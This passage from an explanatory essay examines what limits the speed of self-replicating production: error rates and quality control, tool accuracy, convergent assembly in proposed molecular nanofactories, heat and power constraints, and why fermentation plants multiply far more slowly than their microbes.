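as long as the defects are independent. *Many will enter, few will win* estimates that ribosomes would choose the wrong amino acid more than 5 per cent of the time if they relied on binding energy alone. At 5 per cent, only one in five million proteins of 300 amino acids would be flawless.

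Stikeleather, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Translation accuracy in E. coli*, measured errors across most of the proteins they could detect and found about 1.8 errors per 1,000 amino acids. At that rate, 58 per cent of proteins 300 amino acids long would contain no errors. The bacteria had stopped growing when they were collected, so the rate during fast growth could be different.

An earlier estimate, from 80 pooled datasets, was about 20 times lower and implied that 97 per cent of such proteins contain no errors. Stikeleather and colleagues argue that some of those experiments counted the same correct protein fragments repeatedly, which made errors look rarer. Their own figure fits better with older measurements of one to ten errors per 10,000 amino acids, though still above that range.

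Many errors in protein synthesis do no harm. *Fitness Effects of Phenotypic Mutations at Proteome-Scale Reveal Optimality of Translation Machinery* (Landerer, Poehls and Toth-Petroczy, 2024) estimates from pooled data that 20 to 23 per cent of new proteins contain at least one wrong amino acid. But it classes 74 per cent of the errors in *E. coli*, and 94 per cent in yeast, as having no meaningful effect on fitness.

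At Stikeleather's error rate, an average ribosome has 13 wrong amino acids among the 7,400 in its proteins. The bacteria grow even though, at this rate, almost none of their ribosomes would be flawless.

Suppose a machine has 10,000 parts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being defective, and any defect stops the machine from working. About 37 per cent (e⁻¹) of the machines work. If the factory tests only finished machines and scraps the failures, it has to build an average of about 2.7 machines for each one that works.

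Testing earlier avoids most of this waste. If the factory first builds modules of 100 parts, 99 per cent of them are good. If it scraps every bad module, it uses only 1 per cent more parts than it would with no defects. Even if the tests miss one bad module in 20, about 95 per cent of the finished machines work.

The 204-million-atom Merkle–Freitas molecular assembler could misplace no more than one atom in about 300 million if half its copies were to be flawless. That error rate is thousands of times lower than that of a polymerase without proofreading, though higher than that of *E. coli*'s DNA copying after repair. Some errors might be harmless, since most of the atoms are in the hull. Nobody has measured how often such a machine would misplace an atom.

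### Why copied dimensions drift

Small errors in size can build up even if every part passes inspection. Suppose a workshop makes each new shaft by copying the previous one, with a typical random error of s. After n generations, the typical distance from the original size is

d = s√n

Random copying errors partly cancel because some shafts come out too large and others too small. With a random error of 10 micrometres per generation, the typical drift is 45 micrometres after 20 generations and 100 micrometres after 100 generations. If the tool always cuts 10 micrometres too small, the errors add up, and the shaft is 1 millimetre too small after 100 generations.

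If the workshop instead checks every shaft against the same accurate gauge, the typical error stays near 10 micrometres however many generations pass. Shared gauges also let factories exchange parts. If two workshops each copied their own shafts for 20 generations, their shafts would typically differ by 63 micrometres, enough to ruin the fit of many bearings.

A stock of machines needs only 20 doublings to grow a millionfold, so random drift in size alone might be tolerable for loosely fitting parts. For precise parts, factories in each new region would need their own gauges, which they could check with lasers of known wavelength. Atoms of a given kind are identical everywhere, so a protein or molecular part with the right atoms in the right places is the same size after any number of generations.

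### Making tools more accurate than their makers

The history of engineering shows that machine tools needn't get worse with each generation, as they would if a machine could make only parts less accurate than its own. Hackaday's *When Nearly Flat Isn't Really Flat* (2023) notes that it is easy to make a surface that looks flat, but hard to make one flat enough to guide other machining. Weinhoffer's *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (2017) describes how to make such a surface without already having a flat one.

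The method uses three metal plates. A worker coats one with dye, rubs it against another to find the high spots, and scrapes them off. Two plates can fit perfectly without being flat, because one may bulge where the other is hollow. A third plate rules this out. If a, b and c are the bulges of the three plates, with a hollow counted as negative, a perfect fit between every pair requires

a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

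The only solution is that a, b and c are all zero. The worker also has to turn the plates between fittings to remove twists.

Engineers can correct other errors by measuring an object twice in different positions. *Self-Calibration*, by Evans, Hocken and Estler, surveys ways to measure accurately without an outside reference. One method measures a ruler against a guide rail when both may be bent. For example, a gauge on the rail might read 12 micrometres at some point along the ruler, the sum of the two errors. After the engineer flips the ruler and measures the same edge from the opposite side, the gauge reads 4 micrometres, the ruler's error minus the rail's. The ruler is therefore off by 8 micrometres at that point and the rail by 4.

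Once a 4-micrometre error in a machine's rail has been measured, a computer can move the cutting tool 4 micrometres the other way at that point, so the machine makes a part straighter than its own rail. *A self-calibration scheme for two-dimensional free-form probing measurement* extends the idea to curved shapes, separating errors in the part from errors in the machine tool that measures it. These corrections work only for errors that repeat, so vibration and changes in temperature still limit accuracy.

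### What quality control costs in growth

Cells mostly tolerate faulty proteins or break them down and reuse the amino acids. If 26 per cent of errors are harmful and Stikeleather's rate is right, about 13 per cent of proteins 300 amino acids long contain a harmful error. A cell that had to replace them all would spend about 13 per cent of its ribosomes' time on faulty products. *E. coli*'s 20-minute doubling time already includes any such loss, so error-free ribosomes working at the same speed would shorten it by less than three minutes.

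A finished machine takes far more work to make than a protein, so factories have more reason to inspect and repair than cells do. The table applies the 10,000-part example to a stock of machines that would double in 12 months without defects. It assumes that growth is proportional to working output.

| Strategy | Growth rate kept | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Test only finished machines and scrap failures | 37% | 33 months |
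| Test 100-part modules, missing one bad module in 20 | 94% | 12.7 months |
| The same, with 10% of equipment used for testing | 85% | 14 months |
| Repair finished machines, at 5% of the building cost per defect | 95% | 12.6 months |

Binder's estimate of about a year for the doubling time already includes much of the delay from defects and testing, because his figures come from real factories that scrap parts and own testing equipment. Adding the full delay to his estimate would count much of it twice.

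New factories might have higher defect rates than established ones. If one part in 1,000 were defective instead of one in 10,000, the doubling time would be 22 months with one test per module, before counting the testing equipment. A second, independent test that also caught 95 per cent of bad modules would reduce this to less than 14 months.

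## Building large products from very small machines

Microscopic machines that copy themselves quickly would speed up industry only if they could also build large products such as turbines and houses. Joining trillions of tiny parts might take long enough to cancel out the time saved by fast copying. Designers of molecular manufacturing hope to avoid this with convergent assembly, which joins small parts into larger ones in successive stages until the product is complete.

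### From a nanometre to a metre in 30 stages

Merkle proposed a simple version in 1997, and Freitas and Merkle describe it in detail. Each stage joins eight cubes into one cube twice as wide. Thirty stages multiply the width by about a billion, from a block one nanometre wide to a product one metre wide.

Joining more parts at each stage reduces the number of stages. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's example of a car that robots build from a thousand pieces, each built by smaller robots from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. Ten such levels would separate the car from molecules. Drexler's 1992 desktop factory also has ten stages. Its mills make blocks up to a micrometre wide, and mechanical arms handle the later stages.

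Merkle's machines all move material at about one centimetre per second, whatever their size, so a machine half as large finishes in half the time. If the last stage takes 100 seconds, the whole process takes

100 + 50 + 25 + … < 200 seconds

The last stage therefore takes slightly longer than all the earlier ones combined. This assumes that each machine starts work when it has four of its eight parts. If it has to wait for all eight, the total time is about 300 seconds. Once every stage is busy, the factory finishes a product every 100 seconds.

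The early stages can keep up because they have so many small machines. Four half-metre machines feed the final one, and each makes two blocks in 100 seconds, so together they supply the eight it needs. Sixteen quarter-metre machines feed those four. Each step back has four times as many machines, working twice as fast on blocks with an eighth of the mass. Since 4 × 2 × ⅛ = 1, every stage handles the same mass per second.

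If the machines are scale models of one another, a half-size machine weighs an eighth as much, so four of them weigh half as much as the machine they feed. The last stage therefore makes up about half the factory, and the first stage is a layer two metres square and four nanometres thick. Freitas and Merkle put the factory's volume at 16 cubic metres and estimate that it could copy itself in about 1,600 seconds, the time needed to make 16 one-metre cubes.

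Those large final machines slow down copying. Freitas and Merkle explain that adding one more stage makes the factory eight times heavier but raises its output only fourfold, so it takes twice as long to produce its own mass. By the same rule, a 20-stage factory for products a millimetre wide would copy itself in less than two seconds. It would be fastest to multiply the small factories before building the large stages.

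### When the first blocks take longest

The fabricators, the smallest machines in Phoenix's nanofactory, account for most of the production time because each takes about three hours to build its 200-nanometre block. Phoenix estimates that moving and joining the 140 million billion blocks would then take a few seconds.

If making a first block takes t_b and the final assembly takes t_f, a product takes about

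T ≈ t_b + 2t_f

Even if the final assembly took 100 seconds, the total would be three hours and three minutes. A product eight times as wide would need only three more stages and hardly any more time, but 512 times as many fabricators.

Fabricators and computers make up 7 of the factory's 9.4 kilograms, and the machinery that joins the blocks makes up at most one kilogram. The number of fabricators must grow in proportion to the factory's output, so a larger factory of this kind takes about as long to copy itself as a small one. The cube-root rule applies only when machines of different sizes are scale models of each other and all work at full speed.

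In much of industry today, as in Phoenix's design, parts take a long time to make but are assembled quickly. A chip plant prints billions of transistors at once, but a wafer takes around three months to go through hundreds of processing steps. Workers can then install the finished chips in a server within hours. In 2015 the Chinese company Broad put up a 57-storey building in 19 working days, after spending four and a half months making its 2,736 modules.

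Many small robots of the same size can also build large structures. I-Connect007's *Assembler Robots Make Large Structures from Little Pieces* describes MIT prototypes that can assemble small structures and work as a team. A related NASA project is designing a lunar base that robots could assemble. Such robots don't need a larger machine for each stage, but they add blocks one at a time. A single robot therefore takes about 16 times as long to build a cube twice as wide, while convergent assembly takes only about twice as long.

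### When to stop copying and start building

A small stock of replicators has to grow before it can make anything large in a reasonable time. Starting to build the product too early leaves too few machines to do the work, while starting too late wastes time on making machines that aren't needed.

Hall worked out the best moment to switch. Let R be the amount of work in the job divided by the work in one replicator. After k generations there are 2ᵏ replicators, which finish the job in R/2ᵏ more generations, so the total time in generations is

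T = k + R / 2ᵏ

The total time is shortest when 2ᵏ = R ln 2, or about 0.69R, so the replicators should switch from copying themselves to building the product when their total size reaches 69 per cent of the product's. Finishing the product then takes another 1.44 generations, whatever its size.

Suppose a kilogram of machines can copy itself in a day, and its owners want a 1,000-kilogram product that takes as much work per kilogram to build as the machines do.

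| Days spent copying | Mass of machines | Days spent building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 kg | 1,000 | 1,000 days |
| 5 | 32 kg | 31 | 36 days |
| 8 | 256 kg | 3.9 | 11.9 days |
| 9 | 512 kg | 2.0 | 11.0 days |
| 10 | 1,024 kg | 1.0 | 11.0 days |
| 15 | 32,768 kg | 0.03 | 15.0 days |

Switching four days too early delays the product far more than switching five days too late. But the late switch leaves 33 tonnes of machines, which all needed feedstock and power. If feedstock and power are scarce, switching after eight days is better, because it halves the mass of machines and delays the product by less than a day.

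A product's size has little effect on how long it takes to build. Because the number of machines doubles each generation, a product a thousand times larger needs only ten more generations, as long as supplies keep up.

Hall applies the rule to a simple assembler that copies itself in 28 hours and has to build a faster system with 200,000 times as many atoms. Working alone, the assembler would take more than 600 years. If it and its copies first replicated for 17 generations, the resulting 131,072 assemblers could build the system in another 42 hours. The whole process would take about 21 and a half days.

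Hall also considers a series of designs, each 5.8 times as complex as the last but twice as fast to copy. Each design would run for two generations and then build one machine of the next design. The first step takes about 100 hours, the second 50, the third 25, and so on. The whole series therefore takes about 200 hours, however many designs it includes. Hall points out that engineers would need all the designs ready almost at once, so design work would limit the speed. The series would also eventually need materials, energy and instructions faster than they could be supplied.

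The 69 per cent rule assumes that replicators can switch tasks instantly and work just as well on the new task. The fastest replicators may be the least able to do this. Freitas and Merkle compare a small factory of specialised mills with an equally heavy one made of programmable arms. The mills could copy themselves in one second and the arms in 40, but each mill can make only one kind of part. A stock of mills could switch to making a large product only if the product used the same parts as the mills, or if the stock built new mills first.

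### Heat, power and feedstock

Freitas and Merkle calculate that the mills would need 28 seconds to grow from a microscopic seed to a system that weighs less than three milligrams and places 10²⁰ atoms a second. At Phoenix's estimate of 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, that system would give off a kilowatt of heat. The mills might waste less energy than Phoenix's fabricators, but Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that heat and power impose further limits, which they haven't analysed.

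If making a kilogram of machinery releases heat e, and cooling can remove heat at a rate p from each kilogram of machinery, the copy time T must satisfy

T ≥ e / p

Phoenix's energy estimate implies that e is about 500 megajoules per kilogram. His factory removes about 21 kilowatts of heat per kilogram, so it can't copy itself in less than six and a half hours, no matter how fast its arms move. His estimate of 9–12 hours is close to this minimum.

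Better cooling would lower the minimum doubling time. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) quotes Drexler's claim that designers could cool a cubic centimetre of machinery giving off about 100 kilowatts. If the cubic centimetre were solid diamond, weighing 3.5 grams, the minimum would fall to 18 seconds.

Cooling a large factory that well would be much harder. In a pipe twice as long, the coolant has to move twice as fast to carry away the same heat per kilogram, and it meets twice the resistance at any given speed, so it needs four times the pressure. Phoenix divides his factory into eight slabs with separate coolant supplies, which cuts the pressure 64-fold. Coolant channels still take up about two-thirds of the space inside.

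The problem could be severe for Merkle's metre-wide factory. A solid cubic metre of diamond weighs 3.5 tonnes, so making one every 100 seconds would take 35 kilograms of carbon a second and, at Phoenix's energy figure, about 18 gigawatts, the output of roughly 18 large nuclear reactors. To remove the heat, nearly 150 cubic metres of Phoenix's ice slurry would have to flow through the factory every second, nine times the factory's volume. Even if the product were 95 per cent empty space, the factory would need almost a gigawatt. Merkle's 100 seconds is therefore only the limit set by movement, and a real factory would probably have to run much more slowly.

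Sending instructions is easier, because a product can repeat a few block designs many times. Phoenix allows up to a terabyte of instructions for a complete copy of his factory and broadcasts them to every module at once. The broadcast uses about 0.1 per cent of the energy in a production run.

Outside supplies would soon limit the number of factories. At 200 kilowatts each, 100 million of Phoenix's factories would use 20 terawatts, about as much power as the world uses now, though together they would weigh less than a million tonnes. Reaching that number from one factory would take 27 doublings, or less than two weeks if each copy takes 12 hours. After that, the factories could multiply only as fast as the power supply, which would double every 9 to 23 days even with Binder's lightweight solar designs.

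### Joining the blocks and replacing broken machines

Large blocks must also join firmly. Smooth surfaces stick together without chemical bonds, but Phoenix's figures imply that such a joint is only about a hundredth as strong as solid diamond. He designed interlocking ridges that would keep a large fraction of diamond's strength and need little force to close. Dirt could spoil the joints, so his factory design assembles products inside a sealed balloon.

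Temperature differences could also misalign the blocks. A five-centimetre diamond block expands by about 50 nanometres when it warms by one degree. If its neighbour stayed cool, features at the far edge would be out of line by a quarter of the width of one of Phoenix's smallest blocks. The joints would have to tolerate this, or the factory would have to keep the blocks at nearly the same temperature.

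With so many machines, some will always be broken. Phoenix assumes that background radiation gives each fabricator about a 1 in 4,000 chance of damage in a year. At that rate, radiation would disable around 12 billion of his working fabricators in every three-hour run. He therefore gives each module 4,930 spares for its 8,192 working fabricators, and places them close enough that a spare's block can replace a missing one. The spares make the factory heavier, so it takes longer to copy. This backup might also fail if one particle damaged several neighbouring machines, which Phoenix assumes would be rare with moderate shielding.

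Rintamaki finds Drexler's mathematics good enough to be interesting, though he suspects the machines would be slower than Drexler claims. He is especially sceptical about the step from working assemblers to the first large object, and says he will remain so until he sees such an object.

### How organisms grow large

A large animal also starts as a microscopic cell that copies itself. Forty-five doublings turn one cell into 35 trillion, roughly the number in an adult human. At one division a day, this would take about six weeks, but people take almost two decades to grow up.

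Hall's rule suggests that cells should divide first and specialise only near the end. A body can't do this because it has to stay alive while it grows. Oxygen diffuses fast enough to supply only a fraction of a millimetre of living tissue, so an embryo needs a heart and blood vessels within weeks. Cells that become muscle or nerve mostly stop dividing, and growth then depends on the cells that still divide.

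Freitas and Merkle point out that larger organisms also have more growing to do, because they are born at a smaller fraction of their adult mass. This fraction scales roughly as adult mass to the power of minus one quarter. If one species is 16 times heavier than another, its fraction is about half as large.

A factory can avoid some of these delays because it can leave a turbine switched off until every part is in place, whereas a rat's body has to keep working while it grows. But the factory has to join large finished pieces, which the rat never does because its organs grow already attached.

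Animals may have an advantage over Merkle's factory, because their copying time rises as the fourth root of mass instead of the cube root. Hall found that a factory could in principle match the animals if its channels narrowed faster than they shortened. In his example, each channel splits into two branches that are 79 per cent as long and 71 per cent as wide as the channel before them. He cautions that it remains to be seen whether anyone can design working assembly machinery that way.

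## Why fermentation plants multiply more slowly than the microbes in them

Fermentation plants grow microbes in steel tanks to make food, enzymes and drugs. They are industry's closest equivalent to a factory full of fast replicators. One gram of *E. coli* that doubled every 20 minutes would become more than 100 tonnes after 27 doublings, or nine hours. But a commercial plant takes 17 to 36 months to build, according to *Manufacturing capacity landscape and scaling strategies for fermentation-derived protein* (2023), an industry survey by the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to meat.

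If a dense culture holds 60 grams of dry cells per litre, 100 tonnes of cells fill about 1.7 million litres of tank. GFI estimated that the world had about 16 million litres of capacity for making food proteins by fermentation. At their top speed, the bacteria would fill all of it in just over another hour. After that, they could grow only as fast as people built tanks.

### Oxygen

In practice, the culture would run short of oxygen first. Water at 30 °C in contact with air holds only about 0.23 millimoles of oxygen per litre. A culture that used 0.2 moles per litre an hour would exhaust this in four seconds, so operators have to bubble air through the tank constantly. The oxygen enters the water at a rate of

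N = k (C* − C)

where C* is the concentration at which the water would be saturated, C is the actual concentration, and k measures how easily oxygen passes from the bubbles into the water.

*Single Cell Protein Production From Ethanol* (Almeida Benalcázar, van Winden and colleagues, 2025) models a tank of 600 cubic metres, about five metres wide and 30 metres tall. With the strongest bubbling modelled, the oxygen transfer coefficient, k, was 617 per hour. If the tank used air at ordinary pressure and kept the water 30 per cent saturated with oxygen, the oxygen transfer rate, N, would be about 0.1 moles per litre an hour. *Improvement of a fermentation process* also gives about 0.1 as a high rate for large tanks. Laboratory stirrers that turn more than 2,500 times a minute can reach 0.5, but stirring a large tank that hard would take too much power.

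The oxygen supply determines how many new cells a tank can make, because microbes burn the part of the sugar that doesn't become cells. A gram of glucose can donate 0.133 moles of electrons. If it produces 0.44 grams of cells, the cells retain 0.075 moles and the other 0.058 go to oxygen. Each oxygen molecule accepts four electrons, so a mole of oxygen supports about 30 grams of new cells.

At 0.2 moles of oxygen per litre an hour, a generous figure for a large tank, the culture can therefore add 6 grams of cells per litre each hour. If X is the mass of cells per litre and Y the mass of new cells per mole of oxygen, the shortest doubling time is

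T = ln 2 × X / (Y N)

| Dry cells per litre | Large tank, 0.1 moles an hour | Generous case, 0.2 moles | Laboratory, 0.5 moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 g | 42 minutes | 21 minutes | 20 minutes, the limit for *E. coli* |
| 10 g | 2.3 hours | 1.2 hours | 28 minutes |
| 60 g | 14 hours | 7 hours | 2.8 hours |

*E. coli* can grow at full speed only in a thin culture, because a dense one uses oxygen faster than it can be supplied. *Parallel use of shake flask and microtiter plate online measuring devices* reports that a litre of culture fed 10 grams of glucose, enough to make about 4 grams of cells, already needed slightly more than 0.07 moles of oxygen an hour.

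A tank that is short of oxygen makes 6 grams of cells per litre an hour whether it holds a few cells that double quickly or many that double slowly. Replacing *E. coli* with a bacterium that can divide twice as fast would not increase its output. Some microbes avoid this limit by growing without oxygen, but they get much less energy from each gram of sugar and so make fewer cells.

Pure oxygen raises the limit about fivefold because it raises C* by the same factor compared with air. Almeida Benalcázar and colleagues calculate that their tank could then absorb 1.1 moles of oxygen per kilogram of liquid an hour, though they say this needs experimental confirmation. Nearly three-quarters of the oxygen would leave the tank unused, so the plant would need equipment to recover it.

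### Heat

Cells release about 460 kilojoules of heat for each mole of oxygen they use. If they use 0.2 moles per litre per hour, they produce about 26 kilowatts of heat per cubic metre. Without cooling, this would warm the culture by 22 °C in an hour, and most microbes would soon die.

A tank five metres wide has a fiftieth as much side wall per litre as a flask ten centimetres wide, so it needs internal cooling coils or external heat exchangers.

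In the pure-oxygen design, the cooling system would have to remove 59 megawatts of heat from a single tank. The whole culture would pass through seven large heat exchangers every seven and a half minutes, cooling by 15 °C each time. The cells would use up their dissolved oxygen in about a fifth of a second but spend 20 to 39 seconds in the cooling loop. Almeida Benalcázar and colleagues say that researchers still need to test how the cells would respond.

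### Mixing, contamination and seed tanks

Sugar enters a tank at a few points, and cells near those points can eat it before it spreads. In the 600-cubic-metre model, mixing takes about ten times as long as the cells need to use up their food, so some cells would have too much and others too little. Overfed *E. coli* release acetate, which slows growth at concentrations as low as half a gram per litre, according to *Rules for biocatalyst and reaction engineering*. Adding more feeding points reduces the problem but makes the tank more complicated.

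Operators grow the cells in a series of larger and larger seed tanks, because a large tank started with a gram of cells would stand nearly empty for hours. If each tank holds ten times as much as the last, getting from one litre to 100,000 takes five transfers. The cells need only 3.3 doublings between transfers, but workers have to clean and sterilise every vessel and pipe before each run.

Sterility matters because a stray microbe can multiply too. Suppose one bacterium gets into a 100,000-litre tank with 60 grams of cells per litre, where operators replace a tenth of the culture with fresh food every hour. If its descendants divide every hour, they will match the original culture's mass in about three days, after only 64 net doublings. Contamination in a tank can waste tonnes of sugar, whereas a contaminated flask costs little to replace.

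Cleaning, refilling and regrowing the culture take up much of a plant's time. GFI finds that an average producer completes 50 to 70 batches a year, or one every five to seven days. It estimates that a litre of tank yields about 1.1 kilograms a year when the product is a particular protein, and about 39 kilograms when the product is the cells themselves. A tank that made 6 grams per litre an hour without a break would produce 53 kilograms per litre a year.

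Running tanks continuously can recover some of the lost time. The *2026 State of the Industry report* (Battle, Carter and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3,000-litre trial by the American company Pow.Bio and its partners. The company reported more than three times the usual productivity and half the cost for dairy proteins.

### Building the plant

None of these limits adds much to the time it takes to double a plant's capacity. If oxygen were supplied at 0.2 moles per litre per hour, a gram of *E. coli* would take about 17 hours, instead of nine, to grow to 100 tonnes. If the tanks took two years to build, that growth would take up about a thousandth of the total time, so even instant growth would bring the plant into production less than a day sooner.

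Design, permits, equipment, construction and testing take up most of the two years. Companies told GFI that fermenters alone can take 12 months or more to arrive. At commercial scale, a plant that sells whole cells takes 17 to 24 months, and one that sells a purified protein takes 24 to 36. Purification needs centrifuges, filters and dryers. Companies in the survey spent 28 per cent of the budget for a new site on this equipment, compared with 10 per cent on land and buildings.

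Converting an existing site can cut the time to six months and the cost by more than 70 per cent, since the site may already have water, power and waste treatment. Some companies bought used tanks for a tenth of the price of new ones. But conversion speeds up growth only while there are suitable old factories to convert.

Costs vary too much between projects for a single price per cubic metre to be useful. Matt Lucas, an investor whom GFI quotes, calls every project "a snowflake". According to the survey, a complete plant costs three or four times as much as its main equipment in an established industry, and about six times as much in a new one. A plant with $10 million of main equipment would therefore cost about $60 million now, but perhaps $30–40 million once builders had more practice.

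The sugar supply would also have to grow. If crops stored 1 per cent of sunlight as sugar, a 600-cubic-metre tank making 6 grams of cells per litre per hour would need about 1,800 hectares of crops, and a second tank would need another 1,800.

### How much capacity exists

Estimates of world capacity depend heavily on which plants they include.

| Estimate | Plants | Capacity in litres | What it covers |
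|---|---|---|---|
| GFI, lower | 89 | 16 million | Plants that make only food products |
| GFI, upper | 142 | 40 million | Also contract plants that make drugs or chemicals |
| Synonym, earlier | 150 | About 30 million | Plants in more than 30 countries |
| Synonym, later | 246 | About 50 million | Plants in more than 40 countries, few of them Chinese |

GEN's *The State of Global Fermentation* and AgFunderNews' *Scale can transform the unit economics of precision fermentation* report the two figures from Synonym, a company that keeps a database of fermentation plants. The increase of about 65 per cent may come mostly from Synonym finding plants that already existed, since the number of plants rose by almost the same percentage. These estimates therefore can't give us a reliable doubling time for the industry.

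Growth has been uneven across individual projects. Novonesis (2026) says an expansion in Wisconsin raised its North American fermentation capacity for dairy cultures by about 66 per cent, or nearly three-quarters of a doubling. Liberation Bioindustries (2026) was still building a 600,000-litre plant in Indiana in January, although GFI's survey had reported its first large funding round in 2023, when it was called Liberation Labs. *New precision fermentation facility opens in France to accelerate ingredient innovation* (Nicolle, 2026) reports a smaller step, the opening of a plant in Clermont-Ferrand in September 2026 to help start-ups move from the laboratory to mass production.

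Battle and colleagues list new commercial sites for 2025 in Brazil, Canada, China, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The British site was a million-litre plant that a start-up bought, so part of the apparent growth was existing capacity changing owners. There were also several prominent closures and restructurings that year, and investment in fermentation companies fell from $651 million to $357 million.

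### Penicillin in wartime

Fermentation grew much faster during the Second World War. The Oxford researchers who turned penicillin into a drug needed up to 500 litres of mould broth a week, and at first grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. More than twenty American companies then joined a government production programme, as the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic* recounts.

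The mould needs air, so early producers grew it on the surface of shallow pans. Engineers learned to grow it throughout deep tanks by stirring the broth and forcing air through the liquid. At Pfizer, Jasper Kane argued for deep tanks, but an executive named Smith worried about the cost of losing a 2,000-gallon tank rather than a flask. Smith also feared that a rival might find a cheaper method after Pfizer had spent millions, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*.

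Pfizer took the risk and bought an old ice plant in Brooklyn that already had refrigeration. It opened the plant as a penicillin factory on 1 March 1944 with fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks (American Chemical Society, 2008). Together the tanks held about 400,000 litres, two-thirds as much as the Indiana plant.

HistoryNet gives American penicillin output for three years. The weights below assume 0.6 micrograms per unit, the standard value for pure penicillin.

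| Year | Billion units | Approximate weight | Average doubling time since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 13 kg | |
| 1944 | 1,633 | 1 tonne | 2 months |
| 1945 | 7,052 | 4 tonnes | 6 months |

Penicillin output doubled far faster than anyone now builds fermentation plants, but the number of tanks may not have risen as quickly. According to HistoryNet, researchers also found moulds, including one on a cantaloupe, that produced more penicillin from the same volume of broth.

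The programme was also small enough to get its steel, pumps and chemists from the rest of the economy without the country having to double its supply of any of them. Pfizer, for example, could buy the ice plant's existing refrigeration equipment instead of waiting for someone to make it. An economy that had to double all its industries at once couldn't get its equipment this way. Even so, the wartime figures show that two years per plant is not the minimum doubling time for fermentation output.

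### Whether today's growth is slow for lack of buyers

Penicillin producers could count on the army as a customer, and it received 85 per cent of American output in 1944, according to HistoryNet. Today's companies often have to find customers before they can borrow money for fermentation tanks. Liberation Bioindustries, for example, said months before it expected to start production that customers had contracted for well over half of its plant's capacity or were close to doing so.

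Weak demand explains much of the industry's slow growth. BCG, a consultancy, says that apart from drugs and a few other products, fermentation isn't yet economic at commercial scale. The Good Food Institute estimated that existing fermentation plants could have supplied 0.4 to 2.8 million tonnes of food products in 2022. People ate roughly that much alternative meat and seafood that year, most of it plant-based. The institute concluded that total tank volume wasn't necessarily the limit, although many tanks were the wrong size or in the wrong place.

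The fall in investment is better evidence of what companies can sell at present costs than Synonym's figures, which seem to show demand for much more capacity. If every company that used Synonym's planning tool wanted the largest capacity it had modelled, they would together need more than 595 million litres, about twelve times the capacity listed in Synonym's database. But companies can enter a number in the tool without committing to buy anything.

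Skilled labour is scarce too. Speakers at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Successes and Challenges in Biomanufacturing* (2023) said the United States lacked the workforce and plants to turn laboratory products into commercial ones. Companies told GFI that people with industrial fermentation experience are hard to find and recruit.

The slow growth of today's fermentation plants is weak evidence for a physical limit on how fast such plants could multiply, because nobody is trying to double capacity as fast as possible. There is better evidence that a replicator's speed makes little difference when it can't make its own surroundings. *E. coli*, for example, makes nearly all of its own parts but none of the tank, the cooling system or the sugar.

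A replicator that could make its own tanks could multiply much faster. Suppose a 600-cubic-metre tank and its equipment weigh 700 tonnes. At 6 grams per litre per hour, the cells inside would produce that weight of new cells in about eight days. If microbes could turn sugar into working tanks and pumps as easily as they turn it into more microbes, the oxygen limit would still allow capacity to double in about a week. No microbe can do this, and even if microbes made the plastic for a few of the parts, factories would still have to supply the rest.

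### What automation could and could not remove

Robots and AI could do the work of the missing engineers and operators. They could write the documents lenders ask for, work at night, clean tanks between batches and watch every culture for contamination. They might also standardise plants, which could reduce the extra cost of building in a new industry.

Building plants faster would shorten the doubling time most. By the formula for construction delays, an industry that could otherwise grow at a rate of 1 per year would double every 20 months if its plants took two years to build, and every 12 months if they took six months.

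Automation wouldn't make oxygen dissolve more easily or stop cells from giving off heat. Better tanks can raise output per litre, but they need more power, cooling or pure oxygen, all of which require building more equipment. Crops would still take months to grow. Chemists could instead make ethanol or another food for microbes from carbon dioxide and electricity, which would replace farmland with power stations and chemical plants.

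Permits would take less time only if authorities chose to issue them faster. Demand could rise if automation made the products cheaper, or if a growing industry needed large amounts of chemicals that microbes can make. If neither happened, companies would have no reason to add more tanks, even if robots could build them in a month.
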